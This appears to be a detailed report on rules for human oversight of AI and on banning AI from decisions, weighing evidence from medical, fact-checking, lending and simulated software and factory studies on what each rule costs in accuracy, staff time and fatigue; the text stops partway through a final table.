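An AI's past performance is a poor guide to how it will do in new conditions. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis warning system from the health records company Epic on patients at their own hospital. The system missed about two thirds of those who developed sepsis and did far worse than the developer's figures. Doctors and nurses were still watching these patients, so a missed alert didn't leave them without care. If the hospital had let the software alone decide whom to examine, the same errors would have been much more dangerous.

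This is a good reason to require people to stay involved when AI moves to a new hospital, customer group or market, but only until the organisation has local results. Fixed rules can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, because people wrote them for the AI and the work of their own time.

### Enforcement

A flat ban is easier to enforce than a rule that requires good judgment. An inspector in Illinois can determine whether a clinic's chatbot talks to clients, but would find it much harder to determine whether a therapist thought carefully before approving a treatment plan.

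A law that requires only a doctor's signature on a rejected health insurance claim would allow the doctor to spend almost no time on it. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

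Some newer laws try to prevent rubber-stamping. Utah's, which takes effect in January 2027, requires whoever denies a request on medical grounds to exercise independent medical judgment, but doesn't prohibit AI, according to the National Law Review. The UK counts a decision as solely automated unless there is "meaningful human involvement". Both standards protect better against rubber-stamping than requiring a signature does, but a regulator has to find out what the reviewer actually did.

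Bans can also be hard to enforce. A therapist who pastes notes into a chatbot at home may leave no trace at the clinic. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. If staff think a ban is pointless, its main effect may be that they hide their use of AI.

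### Keeping skills in practice

People who always work with AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

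The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study is a serious warning about skill loss, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the whole drop. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse with practice.

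Even if AI caused the drop in detection without AI, a ban might not be the best response. Suppose detection with AI is 4 points above the old level, and detection without it is 6 points below. The centre still finds more adenomas than before if it does fewer than 40% of examinations without AI. It could also schedule regular sessions without AI to keep doctors in practice, though the study didn't test whether that works. Skill loss is most worrying where people must take over at short notice, because a rule that relies on them as a backup fails if they are out of practice.

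### Does required review catch errors?

Several of these reasons assume that a person who must review the AI's work will find its mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame from the agency and the developer to the employee who approves its output.

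Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then get a say before the agency could proceed. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which at present can usually satisfy a review requirement by assigning a reviewer.

A later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, supports the first part of the argument. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Interviews suggested that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. Better guidance might therefore have helped, but a requirement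 for human review doesn't provide it.

Review can still work. Second readers in breast screening corrected the AI's mistakes more often than a colleague's, and review also worked on tasks where people were already better than the AI. Green's objection is therefore most convincing where the AI is more accurate than people, or where the reviewer has neither the time nor the information to disagree.

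An insurer could meet part of the objection by having the doctor read the patient's records and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. It could also slip denials it knows are wrong into the queue and count how many the doctors catch. Article 14 of the AI Act comes close to requiring this, because overseers must be able to detect faults and override them, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must find.

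## How much does each ban cost?

A rule that removes some ways of doing a piece of work can't improve results for someone who always picks the best way. At best, it forbids something they wouldn't have chosen anyway. An organisation may still want the rule for legal or safety reasons, but it should know how much worse the rule makes its results, measured as the best result without the rule minus the best result with it.

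Calculated this way, the loss from a ban is never negative. But real managers choose less well than this assumes, so a ban can improve their results. Suppose a manager uses mixed work to spot fake hotel reviews because it sounds safest. Based on the experiment with such reviews, a ban on mixing would raise accuracy by 4 points if the manager switched to AI alone, but lower it by 14 if the manager switched to people alone.

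How much accuracy a ban loses also depends on how well people use AI. In the model by Amin and colleagues, someone who combines information perfectly never gains from leaving a case to AI alone, so a rule against AI deciding alone would not reduce accuracy. Real people may not combine information perfectly, so the loss has to be measured.

### One experiment that prices all four bans

Comparing the bans requires results for the same task under each one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; last revised August 2026) reports such results for fact-checking. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve diagnoses on average.

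Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a $20 prize that rose with their accuracy. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates by replacing each raw score with the share of statements at that score that were true, so about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

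Calibration makes it easy to work out how accurate the AI would be alone. If *x* is the AI's probability that a statement is true, the AI should answer "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is below. It will then be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

The researchers compare this with V(*x*), the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing the AI's assessment *x*. They estimated V in July 2024 from 1,501 participants, who each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's assessment.

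| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees it is right, V(*x*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when *x* was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The best arrangement therefore has the AI judge the statements it is fairly confident about and people judge the rest.

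People are also right more often when they see the exact assessment of each statement they receive. Suppose half the statements in a batch have an assessment of 24% and half 81%. People who see the exact figures are right 73% of the time on the first half and 79% on the second, or 76% on average. If they saw only the batch average of 52.5%, they would be right about 63% of the time. Exact assessments help along the whole curve because V is convex, meaning that it bends upwards towards both ends.

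This method can predict the accuracy of arrangements that nobody has tried from a single curve. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the underlying AI assessments vary. The researchers tested this in September 2024 with 2,000 new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements, for a total of 80,000 judgements. They filed the plan for this second stage on 30 August, before it began, according to the study's registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024).

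All five predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

### The price per 1,000 statements

Each of the four kinds of exclusion rule leaves a different best arrangement:

| Rule | Best arrangement left | Right answers | Price in right answers | Staff hours |
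| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | AI decides when fairly sure; people see its assessment and decide the rest | 749 | | 5.6 |
| No mixing | AI decides when fairly sure; people decide the rest without its assessment | 747 | 2 | 4.5 |
| No people | AI decides everything | 733 | 16 | 0 |
| No AI deciding alone | People see the AI's assessment and decide everything | 723 | 26 | 12.4 |
| No AI at all | People decide everything unaided | 689 | 60 | 13.4 |

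The no-mixing rule could easily cause no loss of accuracy (p = 0.44). Excluding people and barring AI from deciding alone both reduce accuracy, and both losses are statistically clear (p < 0.001). Banning AI entirely also clearly reduces accuracy, since unaided people did clearly worse than people who saw the AI's assessment, who did clearly worse than the best arrangement. For statements that AI handled alone, the researchers calculated accuracy from its calibrated assessments, so only the human part of those scores comes from new judgements.

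The staff hours are calculated from the average time per statement. The no-mixing rule saves about an hour per 1,000 statements and loses at most a few right answers, so many organisations would gladly adopt it. A rule against AI deciding alone more than doubles the hours and still lowers accuracy. It does worse than a rule that excludes people, although most organisations would consider it the more cautious of the two.

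All 26 right answers lost to that rule come from statements on which the AI was fairly sure, a little over half of all statements. People were already deciding the rest. A narrower rule that required a person only when the AI's assessment was between 33% and 69% would have lost no right answers.

The loss from a total ban looks less dramatic when compared with always answering "true". Since 65.4% of the statements were true, that strategy would get 654 out of 1,000 right. Unaided people, with a search link on the screen and about 48 seconds per statement, got only 35 more.

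Even with a better way of mixing human and AI judgments, the no-mixing rule would not have reduced accuracy much more. The researchers built a statistical model that combined each participant's stated probability with the AI's, giving each the best weight they could estimate. It was right on 75.3% of statements, only four more per 1,000 than the best arrangement in the table, so nearly all the benefit on these statements came from deciding who should handle each one.

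### Why people with the final say lost right answers

Participants trusted their own information too much. Statements they rated as certainly false were true 29% of the time, and statements they rated as certainly true were false 16% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise the accuracy of people who see the AI's assessment by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave to the AI would add only 0.1 points.

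The radiologists in the earlier study mainly gave the AI's information too little weight, while the fact-checkers mainly gave their own too much. In a model where the correct weight is 1, the radiologists gave their own information 0.87 and the AI's 0.26, and the fact-checkers gave their own 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. If so, the radiologists could benefit from learning how accurate the AI is, but the fact-checkers would gain more from learning how often they themselves are wrong.

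People also put in less effort when the AI's estimate was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the estimated chance of it being true was 100% than when it was 50%. The reduced effort did less damage than overconfidence. It lowered the accuracy of people's own information by about 2.7 percentage points on statements with an AI estimate below 25%, but the effect across all statements was close to zero.

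An organisation that must keep people in charge might try to offset these errors by having the AI exaggerate. The researchers calculated what would happen if the AI reported every assessment above 75% as certainty and treated low assessments in much the same way. Accuracy would seem likely to rise from 73.5% to 74.7%, but it would fall to 73.3% once people learned what the AI's numbers meant, because the exaggeration hides the difference between a fairly safe answer and a very safe one. Simplifying the assessment without exaggerating it did no harm. In the second stage, people were right on 72.5% of statements when they saw three levels, like a traffic light, and on 72.3% when they saw exact figures.

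### The same rules with a newer model

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would change if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, did the fact-checking with web search. They kept the curve V from 2024 and replaced only the AI's assessments for a sample of 5,000 statements. The GPT-4o figures below are also estimates for that sample, so they differ slightly from the experiment's results.

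| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see the AI's assessment and decide everything | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best arrangement | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Statements sent to people in the best arrangement | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Excluding people now loses only about 4 right answers per 1,000, down from 23. Barring AI from deciding alone loses 37, up from 16. An organisation that adopted this second rule in 2024 and kept it unchanged would lose more than twice as many right answers to it two years later.

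People who work without AI don't improve when the AI does. If they still get 689 right, the same figures imply that a total ban now loses about 178 right answers per 1,000, about three times as many as in the experiment. A no-mixing rule still allows AI to decide everything, so it can lose at most about 4 per 1,000.

With Sol, the best arrangement still sends 139 of every 1,000 statements to people. At about 45 seconds each, these take 1.7 hours and yield roughly four more right answers. Most of these statements are near the edge of the range where people do better, so people have only a small advantage on each one.

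Nobody has tested people with Sol's assessments, so the estimate assumes that they would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. They might trust a newer model more, in which case keeping them in charge would lose fewer right answers. The statements that are still difficult for Sol may also be harder for people than those that were difficult for GPT-4o, which would make even the four extra right answers optimistic.

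Some of Sol's apparent mistakes come from flaws in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. If that small sample is typical, Sol's true error rate is nearer 5% than 14%. It would then be hard to tell whether people improve on Sol at all, because some of the mistakes they seem to correct may also come from the answer key.

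### Would experts change the prices?

The fact-checkers were members of the public, and requiring a human decision should reduce performance less when the people are more skilled. As a rough test, the researchers split participants by how well they did on the first half of the statements they checked, then predicted how each group would do under the different arrangements.

| Participants | Best arrangement | People decide everything, with a three-level AI signal | Price of barring AI from deciding alone |
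| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better half | 76.5% | 75.7% | 8 per 1,000 |
| Other half | 74.0% | 71.6% | 24 per 1,000 |

The weaker group loses three times as much under the same rule. A company that lets only its best analysts overrule an AI would therefore lose less by keeping people in charge than one that lets whoever is available do it.

In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best design gives each case to either a radiologist or AI, and rarely to both, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly. A no-mixing rule would therefore reduce performance only slightly there too. Excluding people could reduce performance more than it did in fact-checking, because background information about the patient made radiologists more accurate, and the AI didn't have it.

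Bans have different effects in lending. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors decide whether to approve simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI advice, some saw the AI's exact risk score, and some saw only whether the score was above or below a cutoff. With the cutoff at 50%, the last group was 4 points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI advice. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score.

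In this experiment, the specialists knew nothing useful about an application that the AI's score didn't already reflect. The best possible decision was therefore simply to follow the AI, and excluding people would have cost nothing. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to the best possible decisions, so the full gap was about 10 points. This gives approximate prices for the other rules:

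- Barring AI from deciding alone costs about 100 right decisions per 1,000 if the specialists see exact scores, and about 60 if they see only which side of the cutoff an application is on.
- Banning AI altogether costs about 120.

A lender that has to keep people in charge can therefore avoid a large part of the cost by changing what those people see. The 60 is the better estimate of the rule's cost, because it is the difference between the best results with and without the rule. The 100 also includes the effect of a poor display.

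Showing less of the AI's assessment helped the loan specialists but not the fact-checkers, probably because the fact-checkers had something to add to it. A simple yes or no pushes people towards the AI's answer, which helps only if they would otherwise overrule it for bad reasons. A lender who meets applicants in person may know things that aren't in the file. If so, both a simpler signal and a rule that excludes people would do more harm.

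### When some errors cost more than others

All of these estimates count every error equally. Suppose that publishing a false statement as true does nine times as much damage as rejecting a true one. The AI should then answer "true" only when it is at least 90% sure. At 75%, the expected damage is 2.25 (0.25 × 9) if it answers "true" and 0.75 if it answers "false". The range in which people should decide would also change, but we can't find the new range from V(*x*) because it counts both kinds of error together. The same method would work with a measure that weights errors by the damage they do, but someone would have to collect the data.

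*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula that includes severity:

cost per decision = cost of running the automation + cost of human oversight + (chance of a failure × chance that it causes harm × expected severity of the harm)

Human oversight raises the second term and should lower the chance that a failure causes harm. Total cost is lowest at the level of automation where a little more oversight would cost as much as the harm it prevents.

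Suppose an ordinary error in fact-checking costs $5 and an hour of staff time costs $30. Barring AI from deciding alone adds 26 errors and 6.8 hours per 1,000 statements, for a total cost of $334. The rule would be worth having if it prevented one $10,000 mistake in every 30,000 statements. An organisation that fears a costly libel case could accept that price, even though the rule lowers average accuracy.

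But the reviewers would have to catch that mistake. In the experiment, people spent the least time checking answers the AI was very confident in, so they might miss a confident mistake. We can't infer from the experiment how often they would notice one, because it used statements about politically neutral facts with no serious consequences. An organisation in this position shouldn't assume that reviewers who catch ordinary mistakes will also catch serious ones.

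### AI that may work alone and AI that may only assist

A rule against AI working alone can also reduce how much work gets done. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare an economy where AI can work alone or advise people with one where it can only advise, perhaps because of regulation.

In the model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who try each problem first, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the problems workers can't solve. Each request for help takes some of a solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. For example, suppose workers can solve 60% of problems and each request takes half as long as a worker spends on a problem. Five workers with one problem each then ask for help twice, which takes up all of one solver's time. If the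 solver can solve 90% of all problems, the team of six solves 4.5 problems in the time the same people would solve 3.9 working separately.

AI agents can fill either role, and they all have the same knowledge. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is far more computing power than people could use for advice. Allowing AI only to advise therefore leaves some of that power idle, while letting the spare agents solve problems alone would raise total output. Misuse of advice doesn't contribute to this part of the loss, since everyone in the model uses advice perfectly.

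The ban also changes who gains. Take one of the paper's illustrations, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population, each request for help takes half of a worker's time on a problem, and AI can solve 85% of problems. The model's formulas give these earnings for a person who can't solve any problems alone, where 1 is the value of a solved problem:

| | Earnings of the least knowledgeable person |
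| --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.36 |
| AI that may work alone | 0.43 |
| AI that may only advise | 0.85 |

When AI may only advise, there are more AI agents than people who need advice, so the advice is free and the person keeps the full value of the work. When AI may work alone, each agent could earn money doing that instead, so the person has to pay for its time. With a weaker AI that can solve only 42.5% of problems, the least knowledgeable people lose if AI may work alone but still gain if it may only advise.

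The most knowledgeable people generally prefer AI that is allowed to work alone, because it can do the routine work while they handle the exceptions. If an expert who can solve 90% of problems supervises five AI agents that can each solve 60%, the group solves 4.5 problems on average. Renting the agents costs the equivalent of 3 solved problems, which leaves the expert with 1.5, compared with 0.9 for working alone.

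A government could therefore reasonably accept lower output in return for less inequality, but Ide and Talamàs leave measuring the lost output to future research. They also warn against predicting the effects of independent AI from studies in which AI assistants helped novices most, because those studies tested AI that only advised.

The model assumes that there is always more work than people and AI together can do, which rules out unemployment. In an extension without that assumption, allowing AI to work alone leaves everyone who knows less than the AI without a job, which strengthens the case for restricting it. The model also assumes that an unsolved problem produces nothing, so mistakes do no harm. A company that used the model to argue against human review of medical or financial decisions would be ignoring the harm mistakes can do, which is the main reason for the review.

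## How does a whole workflow perform as the rules tighten?

When an exclusion rule covers a whole workflow, the harm it does on one subtask can affect the others, because the same person has to do all the work reserved for people and gets tired. Pelechano and colleagues study this in HAAS, the simulation of software and factory work that uses the five modes. Its main results involve no real workers or AI, so they show what follows from its assumptions.

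### How the simulation works

One run follows one person and one AI through eight cycles of four subtasks each, or 32 subtasks in all. For each subtask, the simulation goes through five steps:

1. It looks up the five scores that determine how well the subtask suits AI.
2. It checks the rules in order of priority, and the first that matches applies. A rule can fix the mode or just rule some modes out.
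3. If several modes are still allowed, a learning algorithm picks one. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, which tries options, sees how well each one did, and gradually favours those that worked on similar subtasks. A simple preset method makes the choices in the first three cycles.
4. It generates the quality, time and cost of the work. An hour of a person's time costs €50 in software and €32 in manufacturing, compared with €2 and €8 for AI.
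5. It updates the person's fatigue, trust in AI and skill. Fatigue builds up with hours worked and falls with rest. Trust falls four times as fast after an error as it rises after a success. Skill declines if AI does more than 80% of the work for three cycles in a row.

The algorithm learns from a reward that weights the person's well-being at 40%, quality at 30%, speed at 20% and low cost at 10%. Well-being suffers from fatigue, monotony, loss of skill and AI taking all the interesting work. However, Pelechano and colleagues rank the rule levels by cost alone rather than by the full reward.

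### The five rule levels

| Level | Autonomy cap applies if risk is at least | or if autonomy budget is below | Added rules in software | Added rules in manufacturing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, none | No cap | No cap | None | None |
| L1, light | 0.72 | 0.45 | None | None |
| L2, moderate | 0.62 | 0.58 | None | None |
| L3, strong | 0.52 | 0.68 | Supervised mode for architecture design, code review and debugging | Supervised mode for quality inspection, predictive maintenance, process programming and process optimisation |
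| L4, very strong | 0.40 | 0.78 | Human-only mode for requirements analysis and architecture design; supervised mode for testing and refactoring | Human-only mode for safety supervision; supervised mode for assembly |

The cap removes only autonomous mode. The autonomy budget is

0.45 × experience + 0.25 × process maturity + 0.30 × (1 − risk)

Suppose experience and process maturity are both 0.6 and risk is 0.5. The budget is then 0.57, so AI may do the subtask alone at L1 but not at L2.

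L4 keeps the L3 rules, except that architecture design moves from supervised to human-only mode.

### What happened to cost, quality and fatigue

Pelechano and colleagues ran each level 30 times in a standard software scenario and a standard manufacturing scenario. Cost is in euros, per feature for software and per batch for manufacturing. Quality and fatigue are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Cost | Quality | Fatigue | Autonomous | Supervised |
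| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software L0 | 161 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 56% | 17% |
| Software L1 | 162 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 55% | 17% |
| Software L2 | 185 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 23% | 54% |
| Software L3 | 199 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0% | 88% |
| Software L4 | 244 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0% | 70% |
| Manufacturing L0 | 147 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 40% | 18% |
| Manufacturing L1 | 145 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 39% | 22% |
| Manufacturing L2 | 151 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 15% | 53% |
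| Manufacturing L3 | 139 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 3% | 83% |
| Manufacturing L4 | 145 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 3% | 81% |

In software, costs rose each time the rules tightened, reaching 23% above the no-rules level at L3 and 51% above it at L4, while quality fell. In manufacturing, L3 had the lowest costs, 5% below having no rules, and the lowest fatigue. But the moderate rules of L2 were the most expensive there, so a manufacturer that tightened its rules one level at a time might have given up at L2, before reaching the savings at L3.

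The cost figure is the total cost of a cycle divided by its four subtasks. It excludes later damage from a bad feature or a faulty batch. Preventing that damage is a common reason for such rules, so the simulation leaves out much of what they might save.

### Why supervision helped in the factory but not in software

Requiring supervised mode also limits how much of the work the person does. In HAAS, the person does 10% to 40% of a supervised subtask, compared with 50% in peer mode, 45% to 80% in copilot mode and 100% in human-only mode.

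The factory worker did 42% of subtasks in one of those three more demanding modes without rules, and 14% at L3. This drop roughly offset the extra work of supervising what AI had previously done alone, so the person's overall participation rose only from 33.5% to 34.0%. In software, AI had been doing more of the work alone, so the rules added more supervision and removed less of the person's existing work. Participation rose from 23% to 34%, and an hour of the person's time there costs 25 times as much as an hour of AI.

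Pelechano and colleagues call the manufacturing result "workload-buffering", meaning that supervised work shields the person from physical and mental load. This explains the lower fatigue reasonably well but the lower cost less well, because tiredness in the model mainly harms quality. When the researchers switched fatigue off in ten manufacturing runs with moderate rules, quality rose from 0.45 to 0.52, but cost went up by 2%. This isn't a clean test, because the learning algorithm also chose differently without fatigue. Still, L3 probably saved money by using fewer expensive human hours, which also lowered fatigue.

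### Does supervising AI really give people a rest?

The benefit depends on supervision being light work, and HAAS makes it lighter as the person tires. For a subtask that needs moderate judgment, the person's share is about 16% when they are fresh and falls to the 10% minimum once fatigue reaches about 0.77. This does little harm in the simulation, because a tired person's work is usually worse than the AI's, but in a real factory an inspector who checked less because of tiredness would let more faults through.

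*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that approving an AI's work is restful. An approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions, and anticipate unintended results. The paper argues that current interfaces aren't designed for these demands on memory and attention.

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,488 US workers, also links constant monitoring of AI tools to mental fatigue, and that fatigue to more errors and a greater wish to quit. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users said they had experienced this fatigue, and that people who use several tools or oversee several agents were most at risk. The survey relied on self-reports, and people with heavy workloads may also use more AI, so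 it can't establish that supervision caused the fatigue. But it makes HAAS's assumption look optimistic for someone who approves AI output all day.

A rule could also help by keeping a person's workload steady. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) compares a method that varies the number of cases sent to a person in each batch with simpler methods that keep it constant. The varying method is optimal in theory, but the paper notes that swings in workload can cause stress and fatigue, so a constant load might work better in practice. HAAS penalises switching between the person and the AI but has no separate penalty for an uneven workload.

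If the aim is only to protect a tired worker, a narrower rule would be enough. Pelechano and colleagues give one example, which they didn't test, that assigns a subtask to AI alone when the person's fatigue exceeds 0.90. They describe it as a safety exception for an operator who is no longer fit to work.

### A better goal worked as well as a rule

A rule had room to help because the learning algorithm in HAAS didn't always choose the cheapest mode. Low cost made up only a tenth of its reward. In another set of 30 manufacturing runs, Pelechano and colleagues rewarded it only for low cost and speed:

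| Manufacturing | Cost per batch | Quality | Fatigue | Hours per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rules, usual reward | 147.1 | 0.463 | 0.926 | 24.8 |
| L3 rules, usual reward | 139.1 | 0.460 | 0.842 | 23.6 |
| No rules, reward for cost and speed | 133.8 | 0.464 | 0.850 | 23.5 |

Changing the reward achieved almost all of what the L3 rules did, at a lower cost. Under the new reward, the moderate L2 rules cost 14% more than no rules, compared with 3% more under the usual reward. The manufacturing result is therefore better evidence that a rule can compensate for a chooser's poorly designed reward than that strict rules are efficient in factories. Real managers also often pursue several goals at once, and a company may find it easier to impose a rule than to change those goals.

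Besides cost, the researchers support their case for rules by counting how many runs pass a "responsible" screen, which requires limits on fatigue and monotony, a minimum of human participation in high-value work, and mixed work on risky tasks. Under the usual reward, 53% of manufacturing runs passed with moderate rules and none passed without rules. Under the reward for cost and speed, 33% passed with moderate rules and again none passed without them. This result is partly circular, since a rule that forces people and AI to work together helps a run pass a test that requires them to. But it does show that a learning algorithm won't necessarily keep people involved unless someone requires it.

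### Longer runs and other scenarios

With twice as many cycles, moderate rules were slightly cheaper than no rules in both standard scenarios:

| 16 cycles | No rules (L0) | Moderate (L2) | Very strong (L4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, cost per feature | 159.5 | 157.1 | 230.1 |
| Software, fatigue | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Manufacturing, cost per batch | 135.6 | 130.1 | 139.2 |
| Manufacturing, fatigue | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

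The saving was about 1.5% in software and 4% in manufacturing. Software quality was still lower with the rules, at 0.47 compared with 0.49. Pelechano and colleagues didn't run L3 for 16 cycles, so it's unclear whether its advantage in manufacturing would last. L4 lost its advantage there, going from 2% cheaper than no rules after eight cycles to 3% more expensive after 16.

The researchers think results improve under moderate rules because the algorithm has time to learn which of the permitted modes work. Eight cycles give it very little time for this. After the three preset cycles, it makes at most 20 decisions. The standard software scenario emphasises four kinds of work, and five modes for each already make 20 combinations to try. A rule that removes a mode leaves fewer combinations, so it could speed up learning as long as it doesn't remove the best mode.

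*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), a separate study that also used simulated workers, found another way for a constraint to help. It limits how much work each person or AI can take, so an allocator that would otherwise settle early on one worker has to keep giving work to the others, and learns what they are good at. HAAS's rules could have the opposite effect, because an algorithm that may never let AI do code review alone can't learn that AI has become good at it.

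Pelechano and colleagues also tried all five levels in eight scenarios, with ten runs each. The best levels split evenly:

- No rules were cheapest in standard software work, software maintenance, software under deadline pressure, and the start of production of a new product.
- L3 was cheapest in complex software work, standard manufacturing, a manufacturing quality crisis, and a scheduled factory stop.

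The split between scenarios may not be reliable enough to support a pattern, such as strong rules suiting difficult or physical work. A second set of runs covered the same eight scenarios, also with ten runs of eight cycles each, but compared only no rules with moderate rules. Moderate rules had the lower cost in six of the eight. For software under deadline pressure, the cost without rules was 177 in the first set, where no rules was the best level, but 255 in the second, where moderate rules lowered it to 217. The results also differ on whether rules help when a factory starts making a new product. Some setting must differ between the two sets, and it affects costs more than most of the rules do.

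### What the strictest level says about excluding AI

L4 is the only level that adds a complete ban on AI for some subtasks, but it also lowers the threshold for the autonomy cap and adds supervision rules. The 45-euro rise in software costs from L3 to L4 therefore can't be attributed to the ban alone.

The human-only rules, which made the person do some subtasks without AI, probably account for most of the rise in software fatigue from 0.76 to 0.96, though. AI was already doing no software work alone at L3, and supervised mode uses the least human work of the four modes that remained, so requiring supervision for testing and refactoring could hardly have added much work for the person. In manufacturing, the two kinds of rule may have partly offset each other, with human-only safety work adding to the person's load and supervised assembly reducing it. Running L3 with only the human-only rules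 added would show how much of the change they cause.

The simulation also provides little evidence about protecting skills, a common reason to reserve work for people. Skill falls by 0.003 per cycle once AI has done too much of the work for three cycles. At that rate, a loss of 0.1 takes about 33 cycles. When the researchers removed skill loss from the model, the eight-cycle results barely changed.

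### AI alone beat every level

AI working alone was cheapest in all eight scenarios. In the standard ones, it cost €39 per feature and €65 per batch, compared with €161 and €147 for the learning algorithm without rules, and its quality was slightly higher. In software, the algorithm's failure to choose AI more often added €123 per feature, while the strictest rules (L4) added a further €82.

The algorithm's reward includes well-being, but that doesn't fully explain this result. Pelechano and colleagues also used that reward to measure how far each strategy fell short of the better of a person alone and AI alone. AI alone came closer than the algorithm did in all 30 matched runs, in both software and manufacturing.

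The simulated person has little chance of doing better than AI. Working alone, the person becomes completely exhausted and produces software at a cost of €527 per feature, with a quality of 0.17 compared with about 0.5 for AI. AI alone therefore wins largely because of the assumed wages, speeds and abilities. A company whose analysts do some subtasks better than AI, as people did on the uncertain statements in fact-checking, would need to use its own figures.

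Other assumptions have large effects too. Removing the trust model cut costs by 14% in software and 10% in manufacturing. Each reduction is about twice the saving from L3's rules in the factory, or more. The rankings held when the researchers changed each weight in the suitability score by 30%. In preliminary trials, they replaced the simulated AI with two real language models, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and report the same main patterns with slightly lower quality. But the person was still simulated in those trials, and the rules' interesting effects are on the person's fatigue, trust and skill.

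HAAS also has no AI chains, because its subtasks affect one another only through the person's condition. In software, L3 requires a check on most subtasks. In a real workflow, those checks could break up AI chains and take more staff time than in the simulation.

### When adding a person destroys value

HAAS gives mixed work a quality bonus that grows with both partners' participation and the technical depth of the subtask. *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) uses a simulation without that bonus to compare a person, a machine and the two together on easy, medium and hard tasks. The simulation challenges the common belief that adding a person to a machine is a low-risk compromise, the "safe harbor" of the title.

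Each task produces a performance score between 0 and 1. The simulation converts this score into output, multiplies the output by a profit margin, and subtracts a penalty if the score is too low. The margin is between 0.7 and 0.9 for machines and between 0.4 and 0.6 for people. It is only 0.1 to 0.5 when they work together, because the firm pays for both.

The combination can work in three ways. It can score the average of the person and the machine, that average multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2, or the better of the two multiplied by such a factor. For example, suppose a person scores 0.6 on a hard task and the machine 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, let output equal performance, set the margins at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and charge a penalty of 0.8 times any shortfall from a perfect score:

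| Who does the task | Performance | Output × margin | Penalty | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Machine | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 | −0.16 |
| Both, average | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
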